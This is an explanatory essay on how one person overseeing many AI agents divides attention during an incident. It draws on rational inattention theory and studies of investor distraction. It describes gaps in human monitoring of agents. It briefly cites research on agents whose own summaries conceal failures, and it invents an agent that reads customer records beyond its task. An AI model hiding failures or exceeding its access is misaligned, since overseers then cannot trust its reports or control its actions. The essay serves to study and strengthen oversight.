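# How human overseers divide their attention across many AI agents during an incident

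## What it means to watch many agents at once

Overseeing AI agents means watching software that acts on its own, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. One person often oversees several agents at a time, and on an ordinary day can check each in turn. When one agent suddenly needs a response, those checks stop and the other agents keep working unwatched. Which agents get neglected, how badly, and what anyone can do about it are partly old questions. Cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that studies how people work with automation, dates from the early 1980s. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) explains its central idea, which is that automation changes the work people do and doesn't simply reduce it.

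### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to work towards a goal one action at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The model plans, and the software around it, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as editing a file, then feeds the outcome back in. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent halts until a person agrees.

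In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A developer decides in advance how an ordinary program will respond to the situations it encounters, whereas an agent works out its course of action as it goes. People want agents for this reason, but it also means that an overseer has no complete list of things to look out for.

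People come to oversee many agents gradually. Someone gives an agent a task, has nothing to do while it works, and starts a second one. Then the agents begin to delegate. *When AI builds itself* describes this change at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Staff first wrote everything themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that hand hours of work to other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that one agent may pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents. Someone running three agents with a dozen sub-agents each is already supervising thirty-nine, without having had to decide to supervise that many.

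An overseer is a person responsible for watching AI agents and able to stop or correct them. Sometimes the overseer is someone with a separate job, such as a security engineer who watches agents other people have started, but often it is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to get their own work done through an agent while also judging whether each of its steps is safe, and that these two roles blur together.

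Overseers get their information through channels. A channel is any one source of information they can attend to. A log lists an agent's actions line by line. A summary is the agent's own account of its work. Summaries are quick to read but not always reliable, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures. Approval requests come from agents that have halted at a checkpoint. Security alerts come from separate monitoring software, and telephone calls come from customers, suppliers or strangers whose systems an agent has touched. An escalation is a case that an agent or an automated monitor passes to a human.

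Some of these channels interrupt the overseer, while the overseer has to check others. The urgency of an interruption can be a poor guide to its importance. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer whose agents raise minor requests and serious problems with the same alarm, as if needing a juice box opened were as urgent as a bleeding finger.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

"Oversight" covers three jobs, which go wrong in different ways.

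When a person approves single actions, the agent proposes each one, such as deleting a folder or sending an email, and waits for an answer before acting. This can prevent harm outright, but there are many requests, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval fatigue" in which people keep clicking yes without paying close attention to what they are approving. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has argued that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but Mitchell and colleagues, who are much more worried about the loss of human control, describe the same fatigue.

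An overseer watching work in progress has to follow an agent that does not wait for them. They have to keep track of the agent's goal, its progress and the tools it is using by reading a stream of dense records scattered across several components. Watching this way can catch a mistake early, but nothing prompts the overseer to look, so this job depends more on habit and spare time than the other two do.

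Overseers can review finished work at their own pace, but by then the agent may have already sent money or deleted data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch agents' errors. They also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, trusting an agent to follow its stated plan and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

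An emergency elsewhere affects each of the overseer's jobs differently. Unanswered approval requests pile up, and the stalled agents make the delay visible. Reviews can often wait until the next morning, provided the damage is reversible. When the overseer stops watching the other agents, no backlog builds up to show the lapse.

### How many agents people run in 2026

The highest published figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Agents had overtaken humans only in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The ratio is an average across the company, so it can't be used to work out how many agents one person is running at a given moment.

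Managing the agents has become work in its own right. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports from the same study that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. Meta-work includes monitoring agents, but also building tools that make their activity visible, writing specifications for runs with many agents, and setting one agent to check another's output. The 22% is a share of sessions, not hours of human effort, so it does not mean that employees spend 22% of the working day watching agents.

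Outside Anthropic, running many agents is much less common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5% of the sessions. The study excluded non-interactive use, where many unattended agents probably run. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users run one or two agents at a time.

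Jellyfish Research also found that people who do run several agents spend 80% of their time with just one of them. It offers two possible explanations and cannot tell which is right. People may hit a limit of attention once they have more than two agents, which would mean that some agents already go unwatched on a normal day. Or the remaining agents may be running in the background and need little attention, in which case perhaps nothing is wrong. Either way, the number of agents a person runs is not the fan-out, the number that one person can supervise before performance falls.

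### Oversight saturation

Oversight saturation happens when agents produce more than the people responsible for them can review. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they expect in systems with many agents.

Reading everything that even one agent writes takes a lot of time. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, each user instruction led on average to about ten actions (sometimes over a hundred) and 2,400 words of output. At 250 words a minute, that output takes nearly ten minutes to read, or close to forty minutes for a typical session of about four instructions. Users who know their subject well have more to check, because each instruction in their sessions produced about 3,200 words.

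Many agents can produce more output than one person has time to read. Hochstein reports estimates from Anthropic's staff study of how long a person would need, at the same reading speed, just to read one week of output from their own agents. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting, which is already more than a standard working week. In engineering and research it is 424 hours, about two and a half times the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output.

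These numbers are only a rough guide to the work of review, because checking code takes longer than reading it, and a sensible reviewer skips much of an agent's intermediate work, which nobody needs to see. Still, the estimates show that the heaviest users cannot review everything, so they must already be choosing what to leave out. Deciding which channels to attend to first and which to leave is called triage.

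In the same study, agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The same shortage of human attention explains why agents sit idle and why they swamp people with work. An agent that needs an answer waits for it, while one that needs no answer keeps producing output that goes unread. The unread output is easier to neglect because, unlike a waiting agent, it causes no visible delay and prompts no one to respond.

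### One overseer, four channels

An incident is a period when something an agent has done, or may be about to do, needs a response now rather than at the next routine check. The channel that needs the response is the urgent channel, and any channel that shows no obvious sign of trouble during the incident is a quiet channel. "Quiet" describes only how the channel looks to the overseer, so a quiet channel may still have many problems.

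Here is an invented example. An online shop uses agents in the evening, with one overseer, Maria, on duty. She has four channels:

- the log of an agent that pays refunds
- a queue of approval requests from an agent that orders stock
- a feed of security alerts
- a telephone line

She gives each of them three minutes and then moves on, so she sees every channel once in twelve minutes.

At eight o'clock the security feed shows an agent reading customer records it has no reason to open. Maria spends the next 48 minutes cutting off its access, working out what it copied and calling an engineer. At the same time, by coincidence, the refund agent starts paying every refund twice. Each payment is too small to set off an alert and each line of the log looks normal, so someone would have to compare the lines to spot the fault.

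Suppose Maria has a 50% chance of spotting the fault each time she opens the log, independent of earlier checks. On an ordinary evening she would open it four times in 48 minutes, so her chance of missing the fault every time would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. This evening she doesn't open it at all, so the chance is 100%. At twenty past eight a customer rings to say that the shop has refunded her twice, but nobody answers.

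Maria's triage was right on the information she had. A leak of customer records is worse than some duplicate refunds, and at eight o'clock she had no reason to suspect the refund agent. The fault went unseen because the shop had only one person watching and the log could not alert her. An automated consistency check, a program that compared the refund agent's log with the payment company's books, could have flagged the mismatch and would have taken none of her time until then. The payment company's books are an independent record, meaning one that the agent cannot write to or alter.

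### Neglect and three failures that resemble it

Maria neglected the refund log, in the sense that she gave it less attention than it had received before another channel became urgent. Neglect in this sense implies neither blame nor harm. She would have neglected the log just as much if the refund agent had been working perfectly, and the shop would have come to no harm. Anyone measuring neglect therefore has to know how much attention a channel got both before and during the incident, and has to measure the damage separately.

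The shop could have lost the same money in other ways. It might have kept no refund log, or assigned nobody to read it. Without that monitoring, Maria would have missed the fault even on a quiet evening. Or she might have opened the log, seen the paired payments and misjudged them, taking the second of each pair for a correction. Mitchell and colleagues describe one cause of this mistake, automation bias, in which people accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Or she might have understood the problem but been unable to stop it, because only the finance department could switch off the refund agent and everyone there had gone home.

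Each of these problems needs a different fix. A second overseer on the evening shift would probably have read the neglected log. But adding an overseer doesn't help if the log doesn't exist, or if neither Maria nor the second overseer has the authority to halt the agent before the money leaves.

Real cases are harder to sort, as approval fatigue shows. Suppose Maria gets back to her desk at 8:48, finds nine requests from the stock agent and approves them all in a minute. The system's records show that she opened and answered every one. If she used to spend a minute on each, she is now giving the queue only a fraction of her earlier attention. That is neglect, though an investigator who saw only the nine approvals would take it for misjudgement. If she always handled requests at that speed, the incident didn't change her behaviour, and the problem is that she was already saturated. A record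 of which windows an overseer opened will miss this kind of neglect. An investigator would at least need to know how long she spent on each request, that evening and on the evenings before.

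## What rational inattention predicts about neglected channels

Maria had more to watch than she could take in, so she had to ignore some of it. Rational inattention is the theory that people with limited capacity to process information choose what to attend to as well as that limit allows. Economists developed it to explain why firms and households react slowly to public news. Its simplest version predicts which channels an overseer will neglect during an incident, and by how much. It also implies that she can ignore three channels out of four without making a mistake.

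### Attention as a limited capacity

The theory began with the economist Christopher Sims. His *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication line of finite capacity. His *Rational Inattention* (2006) calls this capacity "unitary", meaning that a person has one pool to spread over everything they are unsure about.

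To measure the capacity, Sims borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty someone has about something, in bits. One bit, as Fulton (2017) explains in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, is the uncertainty that a single coin flip resolves. If exactly one of eight agents is faulty and each is equally likely to be the culprit, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions will find it. Lopsided odds mean less entropy. An agent with a 1% chance of being faulty carries only 0.08 bits, since the overseer is already nearly sure that it's fine. (The formula is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each.)

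Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the refund agent is faulty, and a glance at its log lets Maria judge correctly three times out of four. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so she gains 0.19 bits. This measures only what she learns about whether the agent is faulty, though the log may contain thousands of words. Her attention capacity is the number of such bits she can process in a given time.

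Sims separates this limit from other costs of information. A firm can pay for a faster connection, but that doesn't make the person reading the screen any faster. The cost of investigation is also separate. If the head of a drug company thinks a drug has a 50-50 chance of working, a clinical trial that settles the question provides one bit of information. Looking outside to settle a 50-50 question about whether it's raining also provides one bit, but the trial costs far more. The theory fits reading a log well, but working out what a rogue agent copied, with an engineer on the phone, is closer to the clinical trial, and bits measure that effort poorly.

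### Dividing a fixed number of bits

Suppose the overseer is unsure about one quantity in each channel, such as how far the refund agent's payments are from what they should be. Her uncertainty about each quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), whose variance measures how unsure she is. The quantities are independent, so she learns nothing about one by observing another. Her loss on a channel is its importance times the square of her error. On average, this equals the channel's importance times the variance that remains after she has looked.

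With bell curves, the bits she spends on a channel equal half the base-2 logarithm of the old variance divided by the new one. Each bit therefore cuts the remaining variance to a quarter. Let aᵢ be the importance of channel i times its prior variance, meaning the variance before she looks. This is the loss she expects if she ignores the channel completely. If she spends kᵢ bits on it, her loss there is

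aᵢ × 2^(−2kᵢ)

and her problem is to make the sum of these losses as small as possible when the bits have to add up to a fixed total, K, and no channel can get less than zero.

A small increase in attention to a channel reduces its loss at a rate of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, times the loss still left there, so it helps most on the channel with the largest remaining loss. If two channels that both get attention had unequal losses, she could do better by moving some attention from the one with the smaller loss to the one with the larger. At the best allocation, then, every channel that gets any attention ends with the same loss, L. A channel with aᵢ greater than L gets ½ log₂(aᵢ/L) bits, and a channel with aᵢ at or below L gets nothing.

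Engineers call this procedure reverse water-filling. The overseer works on the worst channel until it is no worse than the second worst, then on both until they are no worse than the third, and so on until she has used all her bits. Channels she hasn't reached by then get no attention.

Since aᵢ is a product, a high-stakes channel can still fall below the cutoff. An agent that handles large sums but has never gone wrong has a small prior variance, so the theory predicts that an overseer will drop it before a less important agent with a mixed record.

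The derivation assumes that Maria has to attend to each channel separately. Economists often make this assumption for convenience, but it affects the result. In a case Fulton discusses, a person who needs to know only the sum of several quantities does best to learn about the sum and stay vague about its parts. *Multivariate Rational Inattention* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2022) solves problems with many variables without strong restrictions on the form of the signals, and some of its results differ in kind from earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for Maria because her four channels are in four different places. It would be less reasonable if she had a screen that showed the total money leaving the shop.

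### One urgent channel and three quiet ones

Let channel 1 be Maria's security feed, channel 2 the refund log, channel 3 the approval queue and channel 4 the telephone. On an ordinary evening the values of a are 4, 4, 4 and 2, and she has 3 bits to spend. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured an overseer's capacity in this way.)

If all four channels get some attention, L is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2^(−6), which is the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. This is below every value of a, so all four do get some attention. The first three get 0.875 bits each and the telephone gets 0.375. The three channels other than the security feed have a combined loss of about 3.6.

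When the alert arrives, the value of *a* for the security feed jumps from 4 to 256. All 3 bits now go to the feed, which reduces its loss to 256 × 2^(−6), or 4. The refund log and the approval queue also have losses of 4, so the feed uses all the bits just to match them. The total loss on the three quiet channels has risen to 10.

| | Feed (bits) | Refund log (bits) | Approvals (bits) | Telephone (bits) | Loss on the last three |
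|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, 3 bits | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 3.6 |
| Incident, 3 bits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Incident, 4 bits | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Incident, 6 bits | 3.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 3.6 |

Ignoring the other channels is the best use of Maria's 3 bits, even though it looks like tunnel vision. It keeps the total loss over all four channels to 14, compared with about 80 if she had stuck to her ordinary routine. On these assumptions, training her to keep glancing at the other channels would be pointless.

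If a colleague supplied a fourth bit of capacity, the best plan would be to split it equally among the feed, the refund log and the approval queue, which would reduce the loss on each to about 2.5. The telephone would still get no attention, because ignoring it loses only 2. It becomes worth answering once Maria has more than 4.5 bits, and she needs 6, twice her normal capacity, to give all three quiet channels the attention they had before.

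Neglect also affects how Maria reacts. *Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), shows that a person with limited attention responds to only part of any change, and responds late when conditions keep shifting. In this example the part is 1 − 2^(−2k). On an ordinary evening, Maria's response to a change in the refund log is about 70% of what it would be if she knew everything, and during the incident it is zero. This is a distraction effect, a weaker or later response to one matter because another is taking attention.

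### A fixed limit or a price per bit

The example depends on Maria having a fixed limit of 3 bits. Sims's 2003 model also had a fixed limit, but Maćkowiak and colleagues note that most later work instead assumes people can process as much information as they like, with each bit taking the same amount of effort.

The neglect disappears if each bit of attention adds a constant amount of loss, as in the last row of the table. She then attends to each channel until another bit there would add more loss than it removed, regardless of the other channels. At about 1.65 units of loss per bit, she would choose the same allocation as before on an ordinary evening. When the alert came, she would raise her attention to the feed to 3.875 bits and leave the other three channels unchanged, so she would be working twice as hard.

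A fixed limit still sets an implicit price on attention. Economists call this the shadow price, and it is the value to Maria of one more bit. During the incident it rises from 1.65 to about 5.5, and at that price the quiet channels are no longer worth her attention.

Maćkowiak and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that people choose their total amount of attention than that it has a fixed limit, but fatigue, among other things, could make each further bit take more effort than the last. This leads to partial neglect. If the effort per bit rises in proportion to the number of bits Maria is already using, she increases her total to about 4.7 bits in the incident. She still gives 0.55 bits each to the refund log and the approval queue, but only 0.05 to the telephone, and the loss on the three together is 5.6. That is between the loss of 3.6 when the effort per bit is constant and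 the loss of 10 when total attention is fixed.

If people respond less to one matter when an unrelated one becomes urgent, then, at least in the short run, either their total attention is fixed or each additional bit of it is harder to supply than the last. Maćkowiak and colleagues make this point about a model in which trouble in one financial market draws investors' attention away from another. In that model, the two markets affect each other only because investors' total attention is fixed.

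The inference holds only if the two matters are unrelated. If Maria responded to the alert by suspending the refund agent, she would stop reading its log because there was nothing left to read, even if attention had a constant price. The inference also depends on what "short run" means. A company can hire another overseer by next month, so over a year its attention may have a nearly constant price, but at eight in the evening, with one person on shift, its attention is close to fixed.

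### Options that never come to mind

So far Maria has been estimating quantities. Often an overseer has to choose between a few actions instead, such as stopping an agent or letting it run. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 how a rationally inattentive person makes such choices. The probability of choosing option i in situation x is

P(i | x) = P(i) × e^(U(i,x)/λ) ÷ Σⱼ P(j) × e^(U(j,x)/λ)

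Here U(i,x) is the payoff from option i in situation x, and λ is the amount of payoff deducted for every 1.44 bits of information the person takes in (the unit is 1.44 bits because the formula uses natural logarithms). P(i) is how often the person picks option i, averaged across all situations. The P terms make a person favour whatever usually turns out to be right, and more strongly when λ is higher. Without them, this is the logit formula that economists have long used to describe choices.

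If P(i) is zero, the formula gives zero in every situation, even when option i is urgently needed. P(i) can easily be zero. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy gave the condition under which an option drops out of consideration, and Engh (2026) extended both the formula and this condition to arbitrary sets of choices.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being faulty, and stopping it gains 10 if it is faulty and loses 1 if it isn't. With no further information, Maria should let it run. At λ = 2, under the formula, she looks into it enough to stop 74% of faulty agents and about 1% of sound ones. If an incident elsewhere pushes λ up to 5, she never stops the agent, faulty or not, because finding out is no longer worth the attention. The same is true whenever λ is above about 3.

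Jung, Kim and colleagues show in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that limited capacity leads people to repeat a handful of separate actions, even when they could choose any value on a continuous scale. An overseer who could set a different spending limit for every agent might well keep reusing two or three.

### When the quiet channel is part of the incident

These calculations use the overseer's prior beliefs, which is the theory's weak point as a guide to incidents. Maria drops the refund log because she thinks its value of a is 4. That was a fair estimate at eight o'clock in the original story, where the double refunds began by coincidence. Suppose instead that one faulty software update made one agent open customer records and the other pay refunds twice. The true value of a for the refund log is now 64, but nothing on Maria's screen shows this, so she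 still uses all 3 bits on the security feed.

The total loss is then 4 + 64 + 4 + 2, or 74. If she had known, she would have given 2 bits to the feed and 1 to the refund log, for losses of 16, 16, 4 and 2, a total of 38. Her mistake about the refund log nearly doubles the loss, even though she divides her attention optimally given what she believes.

Maćkowiak and colleagues don't require correct beliefs in their theory, but they warn that incorrect ones can be "even more detrimental" than in other models, because they distort what people attend to as well as what people conclude. If an overseer wrongly believes a channel is safe and gives it zero bits of attention, she gets no evidence from it that might change her mind, so she may go on believing it safe until the incident ends or someone else tells her.

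A connection between channels is not bad in itself. If faults in the two logs tend to be large or small together and Maria knows it, the security feed tells her something about refunds. With a correlation of 0.8, 3 bits spent on the feed would remove 63% of her uncertainty about the refund log without her opening it. The danger comes from a connection she doesn't know about. Even a suspicion would help. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the update had also hit the refund agent, the value she assigned to its log would rise from 4 to 10, and she would give it about a third of a bit. (This is rough, since a mixture of two bell curves is not itself a bell curve.)

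An incident of this kind is likely to be rare, and rational inattention predicts that people prepare less for rare events. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models people with limited capacity who think ahead about what to do in different contingencies. They prepare until the expected loss in each contingency, multiplied by its probability, is the same. This is the equal-loss rule with probability included in the weight. If a joint failure has a 1% chance and an ordinary evening 99%, the loss when the joint failure happens will be 99 times as large as the loss on an ordinary evening. Limited liability makes preparation worse still, because the people deciding how much to prepare don't bear the full losses from a disaster.

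An earlier version of the work, *Inattention to Rare Events*, adds that people are unprepared when the right action in the rare case is uncorrelated with the right action in normal times. On a normal evening, the overseer should respond to an alert by concentrating on the agent that set it off. If several agents share a fault, she may need to halt agents that look healthy, which she never practices in her routine work.

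A more basic doubt is whether the theory applies to incidents. Maćkowiak and colleagues say that it best describes repeated decisions with plenty of available information, where people have had time to learn what is worth looking at. It is less suited to quick, one-time decisions in new situations. Their example is a driver who knows where to look for traffic signs but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Routine monitoring resembles looking for traffic signs, but many incidents are more like the burst tyre, and during those an overseer may do worse than the theory predicts.

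### Laboratory tests

Rational inattention theory passes some tests and fails others. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen of red and blue balls and paid them for choosing the action that matched the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could always be right, but most people weren't willing. When 52 subjects had to decide whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, accuracy was 67% when a correct answer earned 5 points and 75% when it earned 95. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning $40.

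For 81% of subjects, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from the general theory, in which people weigh the benefit of information against an unspecified cost. They acknowledge that the test wasn't demanding, since it mainly required subjects to use what they had learned sensibly and not become less accurate as the reward rose. Subjects varied a great deal. Some were close to guessing whatever the reward, some were nearly perfect even for 5 points, and others adjusted to the reward.

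Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments is better evidence that people choose how much to attend. Subjects could take a safe 50 points or a gamble that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less than 50 if there were 49. With so little to gain, counting was hardly worthwhile, and only 28% took the gamble when there were 51 red balls. They then added an option that paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and subjects who counted 51 red balls could see that the original gamble was the best choice. The share taking it when there were 51 rose to 56%. If people's perception were noisy but fixed, adding an option could not make an old one more popular. Similarly, an overseer with one strong reason to read a log could notice other faults that would not have justified opening it.

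The version of the theory in which every bit of information takes the same effort fit the data poorly. It predicts that someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should make fewer than one mistake in 100,000 for 95 points, but average accuracy rose only to 75%. Averages can mislead when people differ this much, but the pattern held for individuals too. In Dean and Neligh's 221 comparisons of one person at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The data fit much better if effort is proportional to the number of bits raised to a power of about 4, so that each additional bit takes far more effort than the last.

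A steeply rising cost would make channels compete, so this gives some support to the account of neglect above. The support is indirect because subjects had only one task and nothing to neglect. The estimated power also depends on the data, and was close to 1 in an experiment that varied the number of balls instead of the reward.

The prediction that some channels get no attention has weaker support. In a third experiment, with 54 subjects, Dean and Neligh raised the chance that one particular answer was correct from 50% to 60%, 75% and then 85%. Under the standard model, people should stop looking and always give the likely answer once that chance passes a cutoff, which differs from person to person. Only about 30% of those who should have stopped did, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking. The cutoff does affect behavior, but less sharply than the model predicts,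 so some overseers will probably still pay a little attention to channels they should ignore under the model. Some of this discrepancy may come from errors in estimating each person's cutoff.

The standard model also understates the attention an overseer needs to catch a fault that looks almost normal, like Maria's double refunds. In the model, telling 50 red balls from 51 takes no more effort than telling 50 from 60 if the payoffs are the same, but real subjects made more mistakes when the numbers were close. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, though the place makes no difference in the standard model. If overseers are like those subjects, they will be worse than the model predicts at noticing trouble on a channel where they don't expect any.

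People sometimes avoid information for reasons unrelated to their capacity to process it. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite research showing that investors log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, when a rational person might want to look more. Nobody has tested whether overseers put off opening the log of an agent they fear has gone wrong. Such avoidance would be a different problem from neglect through overload, and more capacity would not solve it.

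### Defaults

Xavier Gabaix, a behavioural economist, offers a simpler description of inattention that doesn't use entropy. In the framework that Gabaix (2017) sets out in *Behavioral Inattention*, a person who isn't thinking about something doesn't have a blank in its place. They use a default, the value that comes to mind without effort. What they perceive is

m × (true value) + (1 − m) × (default)

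where m is attention, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Suppose the refund agent is overpaying by $1,000 an hour and Maria's default is that it overpays by nothing. With m at 0.44 she acts as if the problem were $440 an hour. With m at 0 she acts as if there were no problem.

Gabaix found an average attention of 0.44 across studies that had measured it, mostly in shoppers who overlook things like taxes added at the till. Attention was higher where more money was at stake. Using 0.44 as an estimate for overseers would be unwise because their job is to pay attention, but the studies show that partial attention is normal even when nothing urgent is happening.

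Both approaches allow for complete inattention, and with bell curves and squared errors, m equals the 1 − 2^(−2k) that described Maria's reactions, so an m of 0.44 corresponds to about 0.42 bits. They differ over what people can attend to. In Gabaix's model, a person decides how much weight to put on each item in a list fixed in advance, whereas a rationally inattentive person can also invent a better item, such as the difference between two logs. Gabaix's model seems closer to someone with four fixed windows to watch, but it doesn't settle whether the windows compete for attention. If each window has its own fixed attention penalty, an emergency in one leaves m unchanged in the others, just as with a constant penalty per bit.

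Gabaix adds the idea of a default, the value a person assumes for something they aren't attending to. It needn't be the best available estimate. In one of his examples, a shopper may remember an average price of $10.85 as $10. An overseer's default for a quiet channel might be how it looked at the last check, or the agent's own optimistic summary of its work. Two overseers who both ignore the refund log for 48 minutes can therefore act differently afterwards. One who assumes that an unread log is fine will carry on, while one who assumes that it needs checking will open it before approving another payment.

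## How distraction shows up in market prices

Researchers can use stock markets to test, outside the laboratory, whether unrelated matters compete for people's attention. Listed American companies report profits every quarter, often on the same day as many others, and prices and trading volumes show how investors react. According to the investor distraction hypothesis, irrelevant news makes prices and trading respond more sluggishly to relevant news about a company.

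### Why earnings announcements allow a test

An earnings announcement has a known date, and analysts publish profit forecasts beforehand, so researchers can measure how surprising the results were. The surprise is actual profit per share minus the median forecast, divided by the share price. If a company with $50 shares earns $1.10 a share when analysts expected $1.00, the surprise is 0.2%.

If every investor took in the news at once, the price would reach its new level within a day or two. If some investors miss it, the price moves only part of the way at first, then keeps moving in the same direction as they catch up. Economists call this later movement post-earnings announcement drift. For example, if good news is worth a 10% rise and 40% of the response comes late, the price rises 6% at first and the other 4% over the following weeks.

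Distraction should therefore weaken the immediate response and strengthen the drift. An announcement that simply contained little news would weaken both.

*Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) uses a model in which investors dislike risk to explain why attentive investors don't fully correct the price themselves. Attentive investors buy after good news, but each extra share exposes them to more risk, so they stop before the price has risen far enough. In this model, the delayed part of the response gives a minimum for the share of investors who are distracted. The true share can be higher because distracted investors are less sure what the stock is worth, so they trade more cautiously and affect the price less than their numbers would suggest. From the drift on ordinary weekdays, DellaVigna and Pollet infer that at least 40% of investors are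 distracted. This estimate assumes that inattention causes all the drift, and economists have proposed several other causes.

### Busy days and quiet days

Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009), in *Driven to Distraction*, measured distraction by counting how many other companies announced earnings on the same day. The detailed figures here come from their 2007 working version, which covers 1995 to 2004. An average day had 121 announcements, but a tenth of days had 20 or fewer and another tenth had 290 or more.

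The study sorted each quarter's announcements into ten groups by how busy the day was, and separately into ten by how good the news was. It then compared the returns of companies with the best and worst news, after subtracting the returns of similar companies. Over two days, the good-news companies outperformed the bad-news ones by 7.07 percentage points when they reported on the quietest days and by 5.67 points, about a fifth less, when they reported on the busiest. Over the next 60 trading days, the gap widened by another 2.81 points for the quietest days and 7.41 points for the busiest. About 28% of the total response therefore came in those 60 days for the quietest days, compared with 57% for the busiest.

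The drift varied less regularly across the groups than a comparison of the two extremes suggests. It was 8.04 points in the fourth-quietest group and 3.21 in the sixth. Hirshleifer and colleagues suspected that differences between companies caused this unevenness, so they ran regressions on about 117,000 announcements, controlling for company size, analyst coverage, the day of the week and other factors. Both effects remained, and the immediate response was again about 20% weaker on the busiest days. Trading volume was also lower. But these are small average effects in very noisy data. All the variables together explained less than 6% of the variation in two-day returns, so nobody could tell from one company's share price that its investors had been distracted.

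Hirshleifer and colleagues considered three explanations for the pattern other than distraction. They found no sign that more news leaked out in the 30 days before busy-day announcements. Busy-day news also did not seem less informative, since the total response, including the drift, was about the same. If the cause were professional traders running short of money when many opportunities arrive at once, the effect should be strongest in large stocks, where those traders concentrate, but weak evidence suggests it is stronger in small stocks.

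If data services fall behind on busy days, some investors who look distracted may simply not have received the news. In *Role of Data Providers as Information Intermediaries*, Schaub found a weaker immediate response and stronger drift when First Call, a financial data service, passed on earnings figures late. A significant part of the extra drift came around the day First Call released the figures. Quiet days may also be a less reliable benchmark than they seem. *Attention-driven reaction to extreme earnings surprises* (2023) reports that high attention to very good or very bad results leads to overreaction and then a partial reversal, which would also produce a large immediate response and little drift.

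The evidence for distraction is clearer for good news than for bad news, which matters most to an overseer. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that competing announcements weakened the immediate response to good news but had no significant effect on the immediate response to bad news. They suggest that individual investors tend to buy any stock they notice, even after bad news, which supports the price. Distraction would remove some of those buyers, and the resulting further fall in price would hide the weaker response of other investors. Overseers have no equivalent of this buying habit, so the asymmetry may not apply to them.

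### Which news takes attention away

In the published version of their study, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that large surprises at other companies distract investors more than small ones. A count of announcements misses this difference because it gives equal weight to a company that met its forecast and one that reported disastrous results. The finding fits rational inattention with a fixed limit on attention, in which a major alert takes more attention from the other channels than a minor one.

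Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that news from unrelated industries distracts investors more than news from the same industry. The opposite was also plausible, because an investor who follows only entertainment companies might find a rival studio's results more distracting than a bank's. But a studio's record profits might also draw attention to the industry, or make the next studio's figures easier to interpret. When tested separately, both related and unrelated announcements weakened the immediate response. When both were in the same regression, only the unrelated ones had a significant effect, and only those strengthened the drift.

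This suggests that an incident may harm the monitoring of agents doing different work more than the monitoring of similar agents. By investigating one agent that reads customer records, Maria might learn something useful about another, but she would learn nothing about refunds. However, part of the difference between related and unrelated announcements could be due to quantity. With nine industries in the analysis, most announcements on a given day probably come from outside a company's own industry, so a day with many unrelated announcements may involve a much bigger increase in news than a day with many related ones.

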